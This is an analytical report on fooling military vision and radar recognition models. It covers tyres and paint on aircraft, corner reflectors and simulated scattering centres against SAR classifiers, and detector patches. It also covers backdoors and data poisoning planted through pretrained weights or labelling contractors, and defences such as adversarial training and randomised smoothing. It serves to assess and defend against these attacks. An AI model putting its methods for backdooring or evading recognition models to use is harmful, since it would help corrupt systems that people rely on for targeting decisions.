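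In August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with tyres on its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect against drones, but The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* argued that they would break up the aircraft's infrared outline and confuse cruise missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. By then Ukraine had received Storm Shadow missiles, which use infrared seekers to find their targets at the end of the flight.

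The nearest thing to official confirmation came in September 2024, when Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The quoted remarks are good evidence that an American official thinks this, but they don't mention Russia or a missile, or describe any test, so they are weak evidence of what Russia intended. The headline of The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* nevertheless presents them as the US military confirming Russia's purpose. Russia has not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*.

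Even if tyres do confuse a missile, that may not tell us much about CNNs. A seeker that matches images may work more like SAIP, which uses stored templates, than like a CNN. Tyres could defeat such a seeker by making the aircraft differ too much from its template. They could also defeat a CNN trained without images of tyre-covered aircraft, but that would be an ordinary failure under changed operating conditions.

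Moore's main point was about speed. If users can label images of the altered aircraft and retrain the model at once, the trick soon stops working, but if retraining takes six months, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. The side that is hiding has the advantage, because moving a few tyres takes much less effort than collecting and labelling new images.

Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and a silhouette of a submarine, with a fake sail, appeared at one of its naval bases. It painted large parts of some Black Sea Fleet warships black. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* says that the paint was designed to suppress infrared and was very likely meant to break up the ships' outlines for Storm Shadow's image matching. These are plausible readings of photographs, not official statements,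 and they don't establish that any missile missed because of the paint.

Solid decoys have a longer record. According to The War Zone, Ukraine has used them more than Russia has. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He said decoys would have to imitate an aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the activity that normally surrounds it. If an F-35 never moves and no fuel truck ever visits it, an analyst or software comparing images over several weeks can flag it as suspicious.

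### Deceiving people and deceiving software

A person can see at once that a Tu-95 covered in tyres is still a Tu-95, so the tyres make sense mainly as a way to deceive software, or perhaps as armour. A brightly patterned patch on a car roof also makes sense mainly as a way to deceive software, since an analyst would probably notice it and might find it suspicious. A painted silhouette might deceive a person or a model in a blurred image, but in a sharp image taken in sunlight, an analyst could see that it casts no shadow. Nets, natural-looking paint and good inflatable decoys are meant to deceive both people and models.

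Fang and colleagues asked people to compare the team's camouflage with two rival methods. People chose it as the best match for a common feature of the scene in 85.3% of comparisons, and as the best match for the immediate surroundings in 53.1%. The participants judged how well the paint matched and did not search for hidden vehicles, so the study does not show whether an analyst would miss a camouflaged vehicle.

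Whether an opponent needs to deceive a person as well as the software depends on how the other side uses the software. Deceiving the software is enough against a missile seeker that has no human reviewer, and it may be enough to hide from software that triages sensor data. A decoy in triage must first be flagged by the software, then deceive the analyst who reviews it or at least waste some of the analyst's time.

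An attack on the software can attract the attention it was meant to avoid. Hartnett and colleagues point out that a working patch on the roof of their Jeep would have made the detector draw several false boxes on top of the vehicle without hiding it, so anyone who checked the boxes would have been looking straight at the Jeep.

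## Can a model that reads radar images be fooled in the field?

These models can be fooled in simulation. Lemeire and colleagues calculated what four small metal reflectors on and around a vehicle would add to its radar image. A CNN that had labelled the vehicle correctly without the reflectors got it wrong 69.1% of the time with them. But nobody has publicly shown that such an attack works against a radar on an aircraft or satellite. The published results show that the models are sensitive to changes that look physically plausible, but not whether a crew could make those changes outdoors.

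### What the attacker has to change

A printed patch can fool a classifier that reads camera images because ink changes the colour of the light it reflects. The radar that recorded MSTAR used waves about 3 cm long, which a thin layer of ordinary ink hardly affects. Such patches do badly on radar images even when they are added digitally. In *基于有源干扰机的SAR智能识别对抗方法* ("An active jammer-based adversarial attack method against SAR automatic target recognition"), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tried a standard patch attack from photographic research on MSTAR image files. It fooled six classifiers only 9% of the time on average.

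An attacker has to change the echoes to change a radar image. At these wavelengths, the echo from a vehicle is roughly the sum of echoes from a limited number of points and edges, which radar engineers call scattering centres. A flat plate acts like a mirror, so it looks bright only when it squarely faces the radar. Where two or three surfaces meet at right angles, the wave can bounce from one to the next and return towards the radar from a much wider range of directions.

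A corner reflector exploits this effect. It consists of three metal plates joined like the inside corner of a box, and small boats carry them so that ships' radars will notice them. For square plates, the standard formula for the strongest echo is

σ = 12πa⁴ / λ²

Here, a is the side of each plate, λ is the wavelength, and σ is the radar cross-section, which expresses the strength of an echo as an area. For the 30 cm plates that Lemeire and colleagues simulated, σ is about 310 m². A metal sphere would have to be about 20 m across to return an equally strong echo. The echo stays strong over about 90° of horizontal viewing angle and fades outside that range.

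*Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) divides proposals for physical attacks into two groups. Some add scattering centres, for example with a corner reflector. Others electronically alter the signal that returns to the radar, for example with a phase-switched screen, a surface whose reflection an operator can control.

### From pixels to scattering centres

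The digital attacks on MSTAR could set every pixel separately. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) added only one, two or three scattering centres. A standard model describes each centre with seven numbers, including its strength, position, length and orientation. Their program calculated how the added centres would look in the image, then adjusted the numbers to raise the classifier's loss.

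The researchers attacked eight CNNs with full knowledge of each, using 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had classified correctly. Adding one scattering centre to an image fooled the networks 53.7% of the time on average, adding two fooled them 77.1% of the time, and adding three 87.2%. When the researchers tested three centres designed for one network on the others, the average success rate fell to 25.7%.

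The added centres also survived image processing better than pixel changes did. A median filter, which smooths out isolated bright and dark pixels, cut the success rate for one centre from 53.7% to 40.1%. It cut the rate for projected gradient descent, the many-step pixel attack, from 42.4% to 3.1%. The comparison favours the scattering centres somewhat, because Peng and colleagues limited the pixel attack to less than one grey level per pixel to match the average change from the added centres.

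It is less clear that anyone could build what the program designed. The program could put scattering centres in the vehicle's radar shadow, the area the vehicle hides from the radar. Hardly any of the wave reaches an object there, so the object would be almost invisible in a real image. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, therefore required every added centre to lie on the vehicle, which also lets the objects travel with it. When they discarded any centres that fell elsewhere, their method beat the 2022 one on nine classifiers, but they too only simulated the objects.

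*幅值调制引导的SAR图像对抗样本生成方法* ("Amplitude modulation-guided adversarial example generation method for SAR imagery") presents a later Chinese method with the same restriction, which succeeded 35.81% of the time on average against ten CNNs and transformers. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the 87.2%, but a lower rate would make sense if much of the earlier success depended on physically impossible positions.

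Peng and colleagues also added the brightness of the new centres to that of the original image. Real echoes that share a pixel add up as waves, so two equally strong echoes can produce anything from double the strength of one to nothing. The simulated image may therefore differ from a real one wherever a new echo overlaps the vehicle's own.

Part of the attack's success may come from how radar software prepares images, often rescaling each one so that its brightest point is white. In a smaller test with one added centre, Peng and colleagues allowed that centre to be up to one decibel brighter than the vehicle's brightest point, a small margin. Average success rose from 45.6% to 76.9%. They attribute this partly to rescaling, which darkens the rest of the vehicle when something brighter appears. Rescaling images differently might remove some of that advantage without changing the network.

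### Training against added scatterers

In the same study, Peng and colleagues tested a defence by retraining AConvNet, a small CNN designed for radar images, on pictures with three added scattering centres. For comparison, they trained another copy on pixel attacks. The table shows each version's accuracy.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on added centres | Trained on pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
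| Unaltered | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One added centre | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two added centres | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three added centres | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Pixel attack | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training on added centres made the network considerably more resistant to them and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point. But the network still misclassified more than half the images with three added centres, and it became much more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks gave almost no protection against added centres. A developer who reports only that a radar model has had "adversarial training" therefore omits the most important detail, the kind of attack used in training.

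For a radar in the field, the protection against added centres probably matters more. According to a RAND report on the feasibility of such attacks in war, an opponent is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor.

### Reflectors seen from an unknown direction

The 2022 attack used new scattering centres designed for each image, which assumes that the attacker knows where the radar will be. A vehicle's crew usually doesn't know this. Lemeire and colleagues dropped the assumption in SAIPAS, their simulation of reflectors around a vehicle.

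The reflectors pointed in evenly spaced directions, so that with four or more, at least one would be visible from any side. A program simulated the radar pulse, the 15 paths by which a wave can bounce off a reflector's plates, and the processing that turns echoes into an image. It then tried many arrangements and kept those that raised the classifier's loss most on average over many viewing directions.

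The victim was again AConvNet, trained on MSTAR, with a test accuracy of 99.6%. The attacker knew the model and the radar's technical specifications.

| Reflectors | What the attacker knew about the viewing direction | Share of correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four, set at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, optimised | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Four, optimised | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Eight, optimised | Nothing | 82.2% |
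| One, optimised | Angles to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One, optimised | Exact angles | Up to 99.2% |

Earlier studies of physical attacks on radar classifiers correspond to the last row, so much of their success came from knowing the angle. Similarly, the roof patches for cameras worked best when researchers designed a new one for each picture.

The random reflectors are the closest this work comes to a size-matched control. From the gap between 7.4% and 69.1%, Lemeire and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits weaknesses in the model and that conspicuous bright points alone would not be enough. They are probably right, but the control is weak. The random reflectors could be anywhere in the scene and at any tilt from the horizon to straight up, so many were probably dimmer than the optimised ones or farther from the vehicle. A stricter control would use equally bright reflectors, equally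 close to the vehicle, but without using the model to position them.

The test of the attack was also less varied than "unknown direction" suggests. For seven of the ten vehicle types, MSTAR has images only from 15° and 17° below the horizontal, so the radar's viewing direction varied in compass bearing but hardly at all in elevation. Every image of a given type also showed the same vehicle on the same patch of ground. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that the reflectors become less effective if the vehicle moves relative to its background, and that someone would then have to realign them.

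MSTAR images have no absolute scale, so they had to guess how bright the reflectors would be. They assumed that a reflector seen head-on would be half as bright as a typical vehicle's brightest point. The guess could matter a great deal, because Peng and colleagues found that their attack weakened when a scattering centre became too bright or too dim. The simulation also left out waves that bounce between a reflector and the hull, and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. On a real vehicle, some of the calculated positions might obstruct a sight or a moving part.

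### Hiding ships from a detector

All these attacks targeted classifiers, and a wrong label does not hide a vehicle. An attack counts as successful if it makes the classifier label a T-72 as a T-62, even though triage software would flag either tank.

Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, came closer to testing concealment. They attacked YOLOv5-M, a CNN detector, with full knowledge of the model and 100 images from a public set of radar images of ships. Their patch darkens the area around a ship in a pattern they optimised against the detector. With the patch, the detector missed 41.3% of ships, up from 4.0%, and its mean average precision fell from 97.9% to 37.2%. False detections rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image. These could lead an analyst to open the image, which an opponent trying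 to avoid attention might not want.

The best of three older patch methods made the detector miss 30.4% of the ships. But Zhang and colleagues placed the older patches at random and used the correct labels to place their own over the ships, so position may account for some of the difference. They also report no control in which they dimmed the ships by the same amount without an optimised pattern. Dimming makes ships easier to miss even when it isn't designed for a particular network.

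They altered only image files. In the field, they imagine a jammer sending signals to the radar along with the real echoes. A signal that removes brightness is harder to produce than one that adds it, because the jammer's waves would have to arrive out of step with the ship's echoes so that the two partly cancelled out. If the timing were wrong by half a wave, the ship would look brighter.

### Has anyone tried it on a real radar?

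Lemeire and colleagues write in the October 2026 version of their paper that "no validated end-to-end physical flight implementations exist in the literature". No public report from the following two months appears to contradict this.

The word "physical" in a title can be misleading. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) has "real physics domain" in its full title, but its experiments used simulated images of MSTAR vehicles. A Chinese survey, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述* ("A survey of adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition"), calls some earlier work "pseudo-physical" because it applied the physics of scattering only to the finished image and left out how a radar forms that image. SAIPAS models the formation process much more fully, but it still adds the result to an existing MSTAR image.

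Armed forces may have run trials they haven't published. The US Air Force's basic research office helped fund SAIPAS, and three of the five researchers behind the 2023 study of reflectors placed on the vehicle work for the US Army Research Laboratory. A civilian test also seems feasible, since companies sell satellite radar images. One of them, ICEYE, had 48 satellites in operation in June 2025.

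Until someone publishes such a test, the success rates are best read as results for a particular simulation. Camera attacks give good reason for caution, because patches that had worked on a computer failed outdoors in the RAND desert experiment. Radar attacks might be easier, because a corner reflector's behaviour is well understood and the radar provides its own illumination, but they might also be harder, because moving a reflector by a centimetre or two changes how its echo combines with neighbouring echoes.

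### What optimisation adds to jamming and decoys

Armies could hide things from radar long before anyone trained a CNN. A jammer can cover part of an image with noise. A group of corner reflectors can imitate a vehicle, and a radar-scattering net can weaken or break up the echoes from a real one. None of these methods requires knowledge of the software that will read the image. Reflectors are bright, so they might get past the first stage of a system like SAIP, although later stages might reject them.

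Ordinary noise jamming affects the analyst as well as the model, but it is easy to notice, so the other side learns that someone has something to hide, and perhaps where. In *SAR Image Active Jamming Type Recognition Based on Deep CNN Model*, Chen, Cui and colleagues (2022) trained a CNN to recognise which type of jamming an image contains.

An optimised attack could fool a classifier with less jamming power. Zhou and colleagues, who had found that ordinary patches fail on radar images, simulated a jammer that adds a shaped signal to a vehicle's echoes. They used a program to search for signal settings that fooled the classifier with little power. The attack succeeded between 71% and 99% of the time against five CNNs and a transformer, which was the hardest to fool. The search relied on the models' outputs, which an opponent could not normally obtain from a military system. Against models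 it had not been tuned for, the attack succeeded at most 75.57% of the time.

Optimisation may let an attacker use a weaker jammer or fewer reflectors and attract less attention, but the attacker then needs a good substitute for the model, accurate knowledge of the radar and time to put everything in the right place. An optimised arrangement may also stop working if the other side retrains its classifier, whereas a camouflage net keeps working.

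None of these studies compares an optimised attack with a net, a conventional decoy or noise jamming of equal power, so an army trying to protect a tank from an unknown radar has little reason to prefer the optimised attack. Such an attack might be more attractive to an opponent that has captured or stolen the model, or that wants a vehicle to pass as something harmless.

### Does it matter more because people can't check the image?

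Lemeire and colleagues argue that radar is a tempting target because people find radar images hard to read, which means, among other things, that an attacker has less need to be subtle. Unlike a bright patch on a car roof, a few extra bright points in a grainy radar image could easily pass for part of the vehicle.

This is a good reason to expect more harm from an attack that works, but it does not make the attack more likely to work. It also applies more to identifying a vehicle than to noticing one. An analyst who can't tell a T-72 from a T-62 may still see that something the size of a tank has appeared beside a wood since the last radar pass, and none of the reflector attacks on classifiers would prevent that. None of these studies showed its altered images to trained radar analysts, so they don't measure how well people catch such errors in practice.

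The analyst may also have data from another sensor, and according to the RAND report, combining data from different kinds of sensor can reduce the risk. In an ordinary photograph, a tank fitted with corner reflectors still looks like a tank, and the reflectors are visible as metal boxes. But on a cloudy night the radar image may be the only one available, and the analyst would then have the least chance of catching the model's mistake.

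## Can the model be corrupted before it is deployed?

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Poison-then-Hide* that a model can be corrupted before it is deployed. They tampered with the weights of a standard CNN. Then, as an unsuspecting customer would, they trained it further on clean, correctly labelled overhead photographs. The finished model classified the type of scene correctly 92.9% of the time, but when the researchers added a particular faint pattern to the photographs, it classified 87% of them as car parks.

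Reflectors, patches and altered image files can fool a finished model, but an opponent who gains access to the model earlier can choose what weakness it will have.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means putting bad examples into the training data. Random wrong labels lower overall accuracy, which an ordinary test would show. A more careful attacker might change the labels of only one type of missile launcher, so that the model learns to classify it as a timber lorry. If that launcher appears in 1% of the test images, missing every one lowers overall accuracy by just one percentage point. If the same people labelled the test images in the same way, the test would count those mistakes as correct answers.

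A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted during training that a chosen trigger switches on. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a simple trigger, a small white square in the corner of some training images, and gives all those images the same false label. Because the square predicts that label very well, training rewards the network for relying on it, just as it would reward using grass to recognise tanks. Without the square, the network relies on everything else it has learned.

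Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor because their images don't contain the trigger. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), a backdoored model should give the same results on clean images as an equivalent clean model. Researchers measure a backdoor by adding the trigger to a second set of test images, which they can do only because they know the trigger.

### Who can reach each stage

The people who run the sensors, data links and image archives, including staff at commercial satellite companies, have the first opportunity to corrupt the training data. The opponent also has some influence, even without breaking into any system, because it controls what the sensors see. As a speculative example, suppose it put the same marking on its supply trucks for years and never on its launchers. Honest labellers would then produce training data in which the marking indicated a truck, and the opponent could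 later paint it on a launcher.

Labelling gives many more people access. NGA buys labels through Sequoia, a programme capped at $708 million over up to seven years. NGA describes it as its largest labelling effort to date and says it will support NGA Maven. For comparison, an article that NGA quotes on its website estimates that the world had spent about $800 million on data labelling two years earlier.

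One company, Enabled Intelligence, won the contract in September 2025 (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). It has since teamed up with Seekr to expand its labelling for NGA and defence programmes (Edwards, *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, 2026). A single main contractor is easier to vet than dozens, but a dishonest manager there or an intruder in its computers could affect many models at once. NGA's own staff also have access at this stage, because the agency wants to turn more of its analysts' recorded observations into labels.

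NGA is also exploring simulated training data. The people who build the 3D models and run the simulator can alter thousands of images with one change, and the labels will still look right.

Developers usually start with a network that someone else has pretrained on a large collection of images, then fine-tune it by training it further on their own images. Whoever pretrained the network could have tampered with it, and so could anyone able to replace the file before the developers download it.

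During fine-tuning, the vendor's engineers and its cloud provider may be able to change the training procedure as well as the data. Sun and colleagues also list flaws and backdoors in the machine-learning software as risks.

An opponent's last opportunity to corrupt the model comes when it is updated in the field, as users correct its mistakes and engineers retrain it on the corrections. Sun and colleagues warn that images an opponent has altered to fool the model can enter its training data then. Overnight retraining helped Maven's models cope with conditions in Ukraine, and fast retraining is also the best response to tyres on a bomber's wings, but it makes altered images harder to keep out because it leaves little time to check the new labels.

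### What the experiments found

The table gives results for overhead photographs and for MSTAR radar images. All the triggers were digital.

| What the attacker altered | Accuracy without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights; customer used photographs from the attacker's collection (Jin and colleagues) | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| Pretrained weights; customer used a different collection (Jin and colleagues) | 89.0% | 94.1% |
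| 10% of dishonest contributors' radar images (Hou and colleagues) | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| 30% of dishonest contributors' radar images (Hou and colleagues) | 85.3% | 97.3% |

Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network without altering any of the customer's data. They first taught the network both the ordinary task and the response to the trigger, then trained it further to suppress that response. Before the customer's fine-tuning, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time, so anyone who tested the downloaded network with the trigger itself would have found almost nothing. Fine-tuning on clean data brought the response back. The researchers think this happens because the backdoor relies on the same features as the ordinary task, so training that strengthens the task doesn't erase it.

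The attacker has to guess what the customer will use the network for. In a test with images of digits, the attack's success rate fell from 45% to 0.04% when the customer fine-tuned the network on a very different set of digits. The experiments with overhead imagery also used images of whole scenes, such as car parks, and did not test vehicle identification.

*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies federated learning, in which several organisations each train a shared model on their own images and send a central server only the resulting changes to the model. This might suit allies who won't hand over raw intelligence, but nobody else can inspect a contributor's images. The trigger used in the attack was a small bright patch, disguised to be hard to see.

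Without an attack, the shared model scored about 95%, so the backdoors in the table lowered its score by roughly four to ten points. A buyer who expected 95% would probably question a score of 85%. A score of 91% is easier to dismiss, since small changes in the data or training can have a similar effect. In a separate test with one dishonest contributor out of ten, accuracy was 92.8% and the trigger worked 85.2% of the time.

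In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) also planted backdoors in six types of radar classifier, searching for triggers that were both effective and hard to see. They describe their study as the first of its kind on SAR image classification, which suggests that this research is still new.

A digital trigger is awkward for a military attacker, who must corrupt the training and later alter the image file, whereas a physical trigger could be painted on the vehicle. The best evidence on physical triggers comes from street-level photographs of road signs. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to overlook any sign with a blue square on it. The detectors missed the signs in 93% to 98% of digital tests and in 60% to 85% of tests on photographs of real signs with real squares.

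Dunnett and colleagues got these results by altering half the training images and changing the loss function, which a labeller could not do. An earlier method that altered only the data caused one detector to miss signs in 62% of digital tests and another in 4%. With physical triggers, these rates fell to 15% and under 1%. The researchers conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. On this evidence, a dishonest vendor, who could change the loss function as well as the data, is more dangerous than a dishonest labeller.

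But a labeller can still do harm. *CIS-BA* (2025) used an arrangement of ordinary things, a person holding an umbrella overhead, as its trigger. On one test video, the attack's success levelled off once about 0.9% of the training data contained the trigger, and normal detection stayed stable.

A physical trigger also has to be large enough to show up in images taken from above. Dunnett and colleagues made each digital square about a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side, and never smaller than four pixels. On a truck 2.5 m wide, such a square would be between four and five pixels wide in a drone image with 5.6 cm pixels, but less than one pixel wide in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels. An attacker could paint a bigger square. An attacker who controls the training can also teach the model to respond to a plain shape that survives blurring, whereas the designer of an adversarial patch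 has to find a pattern that happens to fool the model.

### How strong is the case that this is a real threat?

Jin, Hou, Dunnett and their colleagues planted their own backdoors, so their results show what an attacker could do, not that anyone has done it to a military system. A lack of public cases would offer little reassurance, because a working backdoor might never be noticed and a government that found one would have good reasons to keep quiet.

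Sun and colleagues consider attacks on finished models the greater threat, because in many sensitive fields an attacker has little access to the training data. This argument is reasonable for classified images labelled by vetted staff, but much weaker for pretrained weights, which anyone can publish, and for data from a long chain of contractors.

### Checking the data and the weights

Provenance records list where each image, label and weight file came from and who has changed it. If they include a digital fingerprint of each file, they can reveal that someone has swapped or edited a file since it was recorded, but they can't show that the file was sound to begin with. If an attacker publishes a tampered network under their own name, its record will be accurate. The records are probably most useful after someone finds a problem with a file, because they show which other models used it.

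In a label audit, a second person checks a sample of the labels. If an attacker has falsified 0.9% of the labels, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one false label about 93% of the time. But if honest labellers get 3% wrong, the two or three malicious labels in the sample may not stand out among about nine honest mistakes. Correcting those few would barely help, since a set of a million labels would contain 9,000 malicious ones. The auditor has to notice a pattern, such as a group of errors from one account.

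Some attacks leave every label correct, so an audit that only compared labels with objects would pass the poisoned data. One method that Dunnett and colleagues tested puts triggers in the background of training images, so that the detector learns to associate the triggers with the absence of an object. This caused the detector to miss objects in 32% to 38% of tests, and in 55% to 80% when the triggers varied in size.

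Trigger searches examine the finished model instead. For each class, a trigger search called Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model may have a backdoor. Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five of their fine-tuned models. It flagged one model, but the five classes it ranked most suspicious did not include the backdoor's actual target class. Another trigger search, DECREE, flagged none of the models.

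A third program, CLIP-Inspector, did much better, but it works only on CLIP models, a family of networks trained on pictures and captions. It detected all five backdoored CLIP models, and its repair cut the trigger's success rate to about 2% while accuracy stayed at 95%.

Published detection rates may also be too optimistic. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) found that when only enough data was altered for a success rate of about 90%, the backdoors were substantially harder to detect than those in the original tests of the defences.

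Retraining on a small amount of trusted data does not remove the need for the search. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the signs still vanished more than 40% of the time. Jin and colleagues removed the parts of the fine-tuned network that stayed inactive on clean images. This lowered the trigger's success rate to 20%, but it also lowered accuracy to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the trigger's success rate to 48%.

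Training the suspect network to imitate one known to be clean was more successful. After this and another round of ordinary training, the trigger worked 7% of the time, compared with 25% when the suspect network imitated a pruned network. A trustworthy second network is therefore valuable. Ideally a separate team would produce it, starting from different weights and using different labellers, because two models trained on the same poisoned labels can learn the same backdoor. This is expensive, and NGA's decision to give its largest labelling contract to one company may make a second source of labels harder to find.

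### If someone steals the model

An opponent may want to copy the model instead of changing it. The vendor, its cloud provider and the agency all hold copies, and NGA's plan to supply vision models for autonomous systems would put more copies on machines that can crash behind enemy lines. Encryption would make the weights harder to extract from a wreck, but a drone that runs the model on board must be able to decrypt the weights.

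An attacker who steals the model has white-box access to it, so they can calculate an attack and test it as often as they like without being noticed. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, added scattering centres fooled a radar classifier far more often when the attacker knew the model than when they didn't. The attacker would still need to know where the radar will be and build the reflectors that produce those scattering centres.

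If the developer started from public weights, the attacker may not need to steal anything. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes how an attacker can use only the public network to fool models fine-tuned from it, without knowing their task or training data. Keeping the name of the starting network secret would make this harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from warning the developer if they found a backdoor in the public file.

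## How much protection do the known defences give?

The known defences give partial protection, mostly against attacks that the defender expected. After adversarial training, three radar CNNs were correct between 75% and 84% of the time under the kind of attack they had trained on. Another method offers mathematically proven protection, but only against changes far smaller than a printed patch. Many other defences have failed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

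### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on each image as it stands. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the limit ε:

minimise, over the weights, the average of [ max L(f(x′), y), subject to |x′ − x| ≤ ε at every pixel ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from earlier, which is to maximise the loss. Training minimises that maximum, so researchers call this a min-max objective. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the training program approximates it by running projected gradient descent against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much calculation as usual.

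Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three CNNs this way on MSTAR, with a limit of 8/255, then attacked them with 20 steps instead of ten.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% |

The results don't include undefended versions of these networks, so the gain is hard to state exactly. It is probably large, since a smaller change cut an undefended graph network's accuracy to 11.79% on the same benchmark. On FUSAR-Ship, a harder set of radar ship images, the three networks scored only 45% to 55% without an attack and 39% to 42% under attack.

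Adversarial training often needs a wider or deeper network, which is a problem on a small satellite or drone. After this training, Wickramasinghe and colleagues cut AlexNet to about an eighteenth of its size, and its accuracy under attack fell by only 2.3 percentage points.

The protection weakens gradually as the attack gets stronger. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a network trained on attacks of several strengths classified 94.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.0% under attacks limited to 1/255, 69.4% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255.

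### What the training costs, and what it leaves out

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes two explanations for the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse.

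As an invented example, suppose the shape of the hull alone identifies 90% of vehicles, and a faint texture raises that to 98%. An attacker who can change each pixel by a few grey levels can reverse the texture but not the hull shape. A network that uses both is right 98% of the time without an attack and perhaps 10% of the time under one. Adversarial training makes the network ignore the texture, so it is right about 90% of the time with or without an attack.

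If all errors mattered equally, the defence would be worthwhile only when an opponent attacked more than about one image in eleven. But an opponent would choose the images that matter most, so the defence could be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack. Extra unlabelled images can also reduce the loss of accuracy on unattacked images, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, and armed forces have plenty of them.

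Adversarial training protects weakly against unfamiliar attacks because its objective maximises the loss only over changes of up to ε per pixel. A patch or a metal reflector changes a few pixels by far more than that. Peng and colleagues found that training a radar network on pixel attacks gave almost no protection against added scattering centres.

A defender of an overhead detector may have only a few hundred labelled images from the right camera. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried adversarial training on a car detector under those conditions in *ARMOR*, an unrelated study with the same short title. They found it highly unstable, with bad results in every setting. They also cite an earlier detector defence that lowered mean average precision on unaltered images by 36%.

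### A proof for very small changes

Randomised smoothing can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label stays the same as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

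R = (s/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB))

Here s is the noise level, on the same scale as the pixel values. pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. R is the limit on the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

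The proof works because altering the image shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If that shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new sets of copies largely overlap, and most copies keep their labels. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the attacker's change. With s = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, a change of 0.16 could lower the winning label's probability to 0.74 at worst, and a change of 0.32 could lower it to 0.5, equal to the runner-up's. The formula gives the same limit: 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

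A total change of 0.32, spread evenly over a 128 × 128 chip, is 0.0025 per pixel, or about two thirds of one grey level. A two-metre decal in a drone image might cover 36 × 36 pixels. If it changed each of them by 100 grey levels, the total change would be about 14, or 44 times the 0.32 radius.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At a radius of 0.5, they certified correct answers for 49% of the images, and the smoothed network's ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, these figures fell to 12% and 44%.

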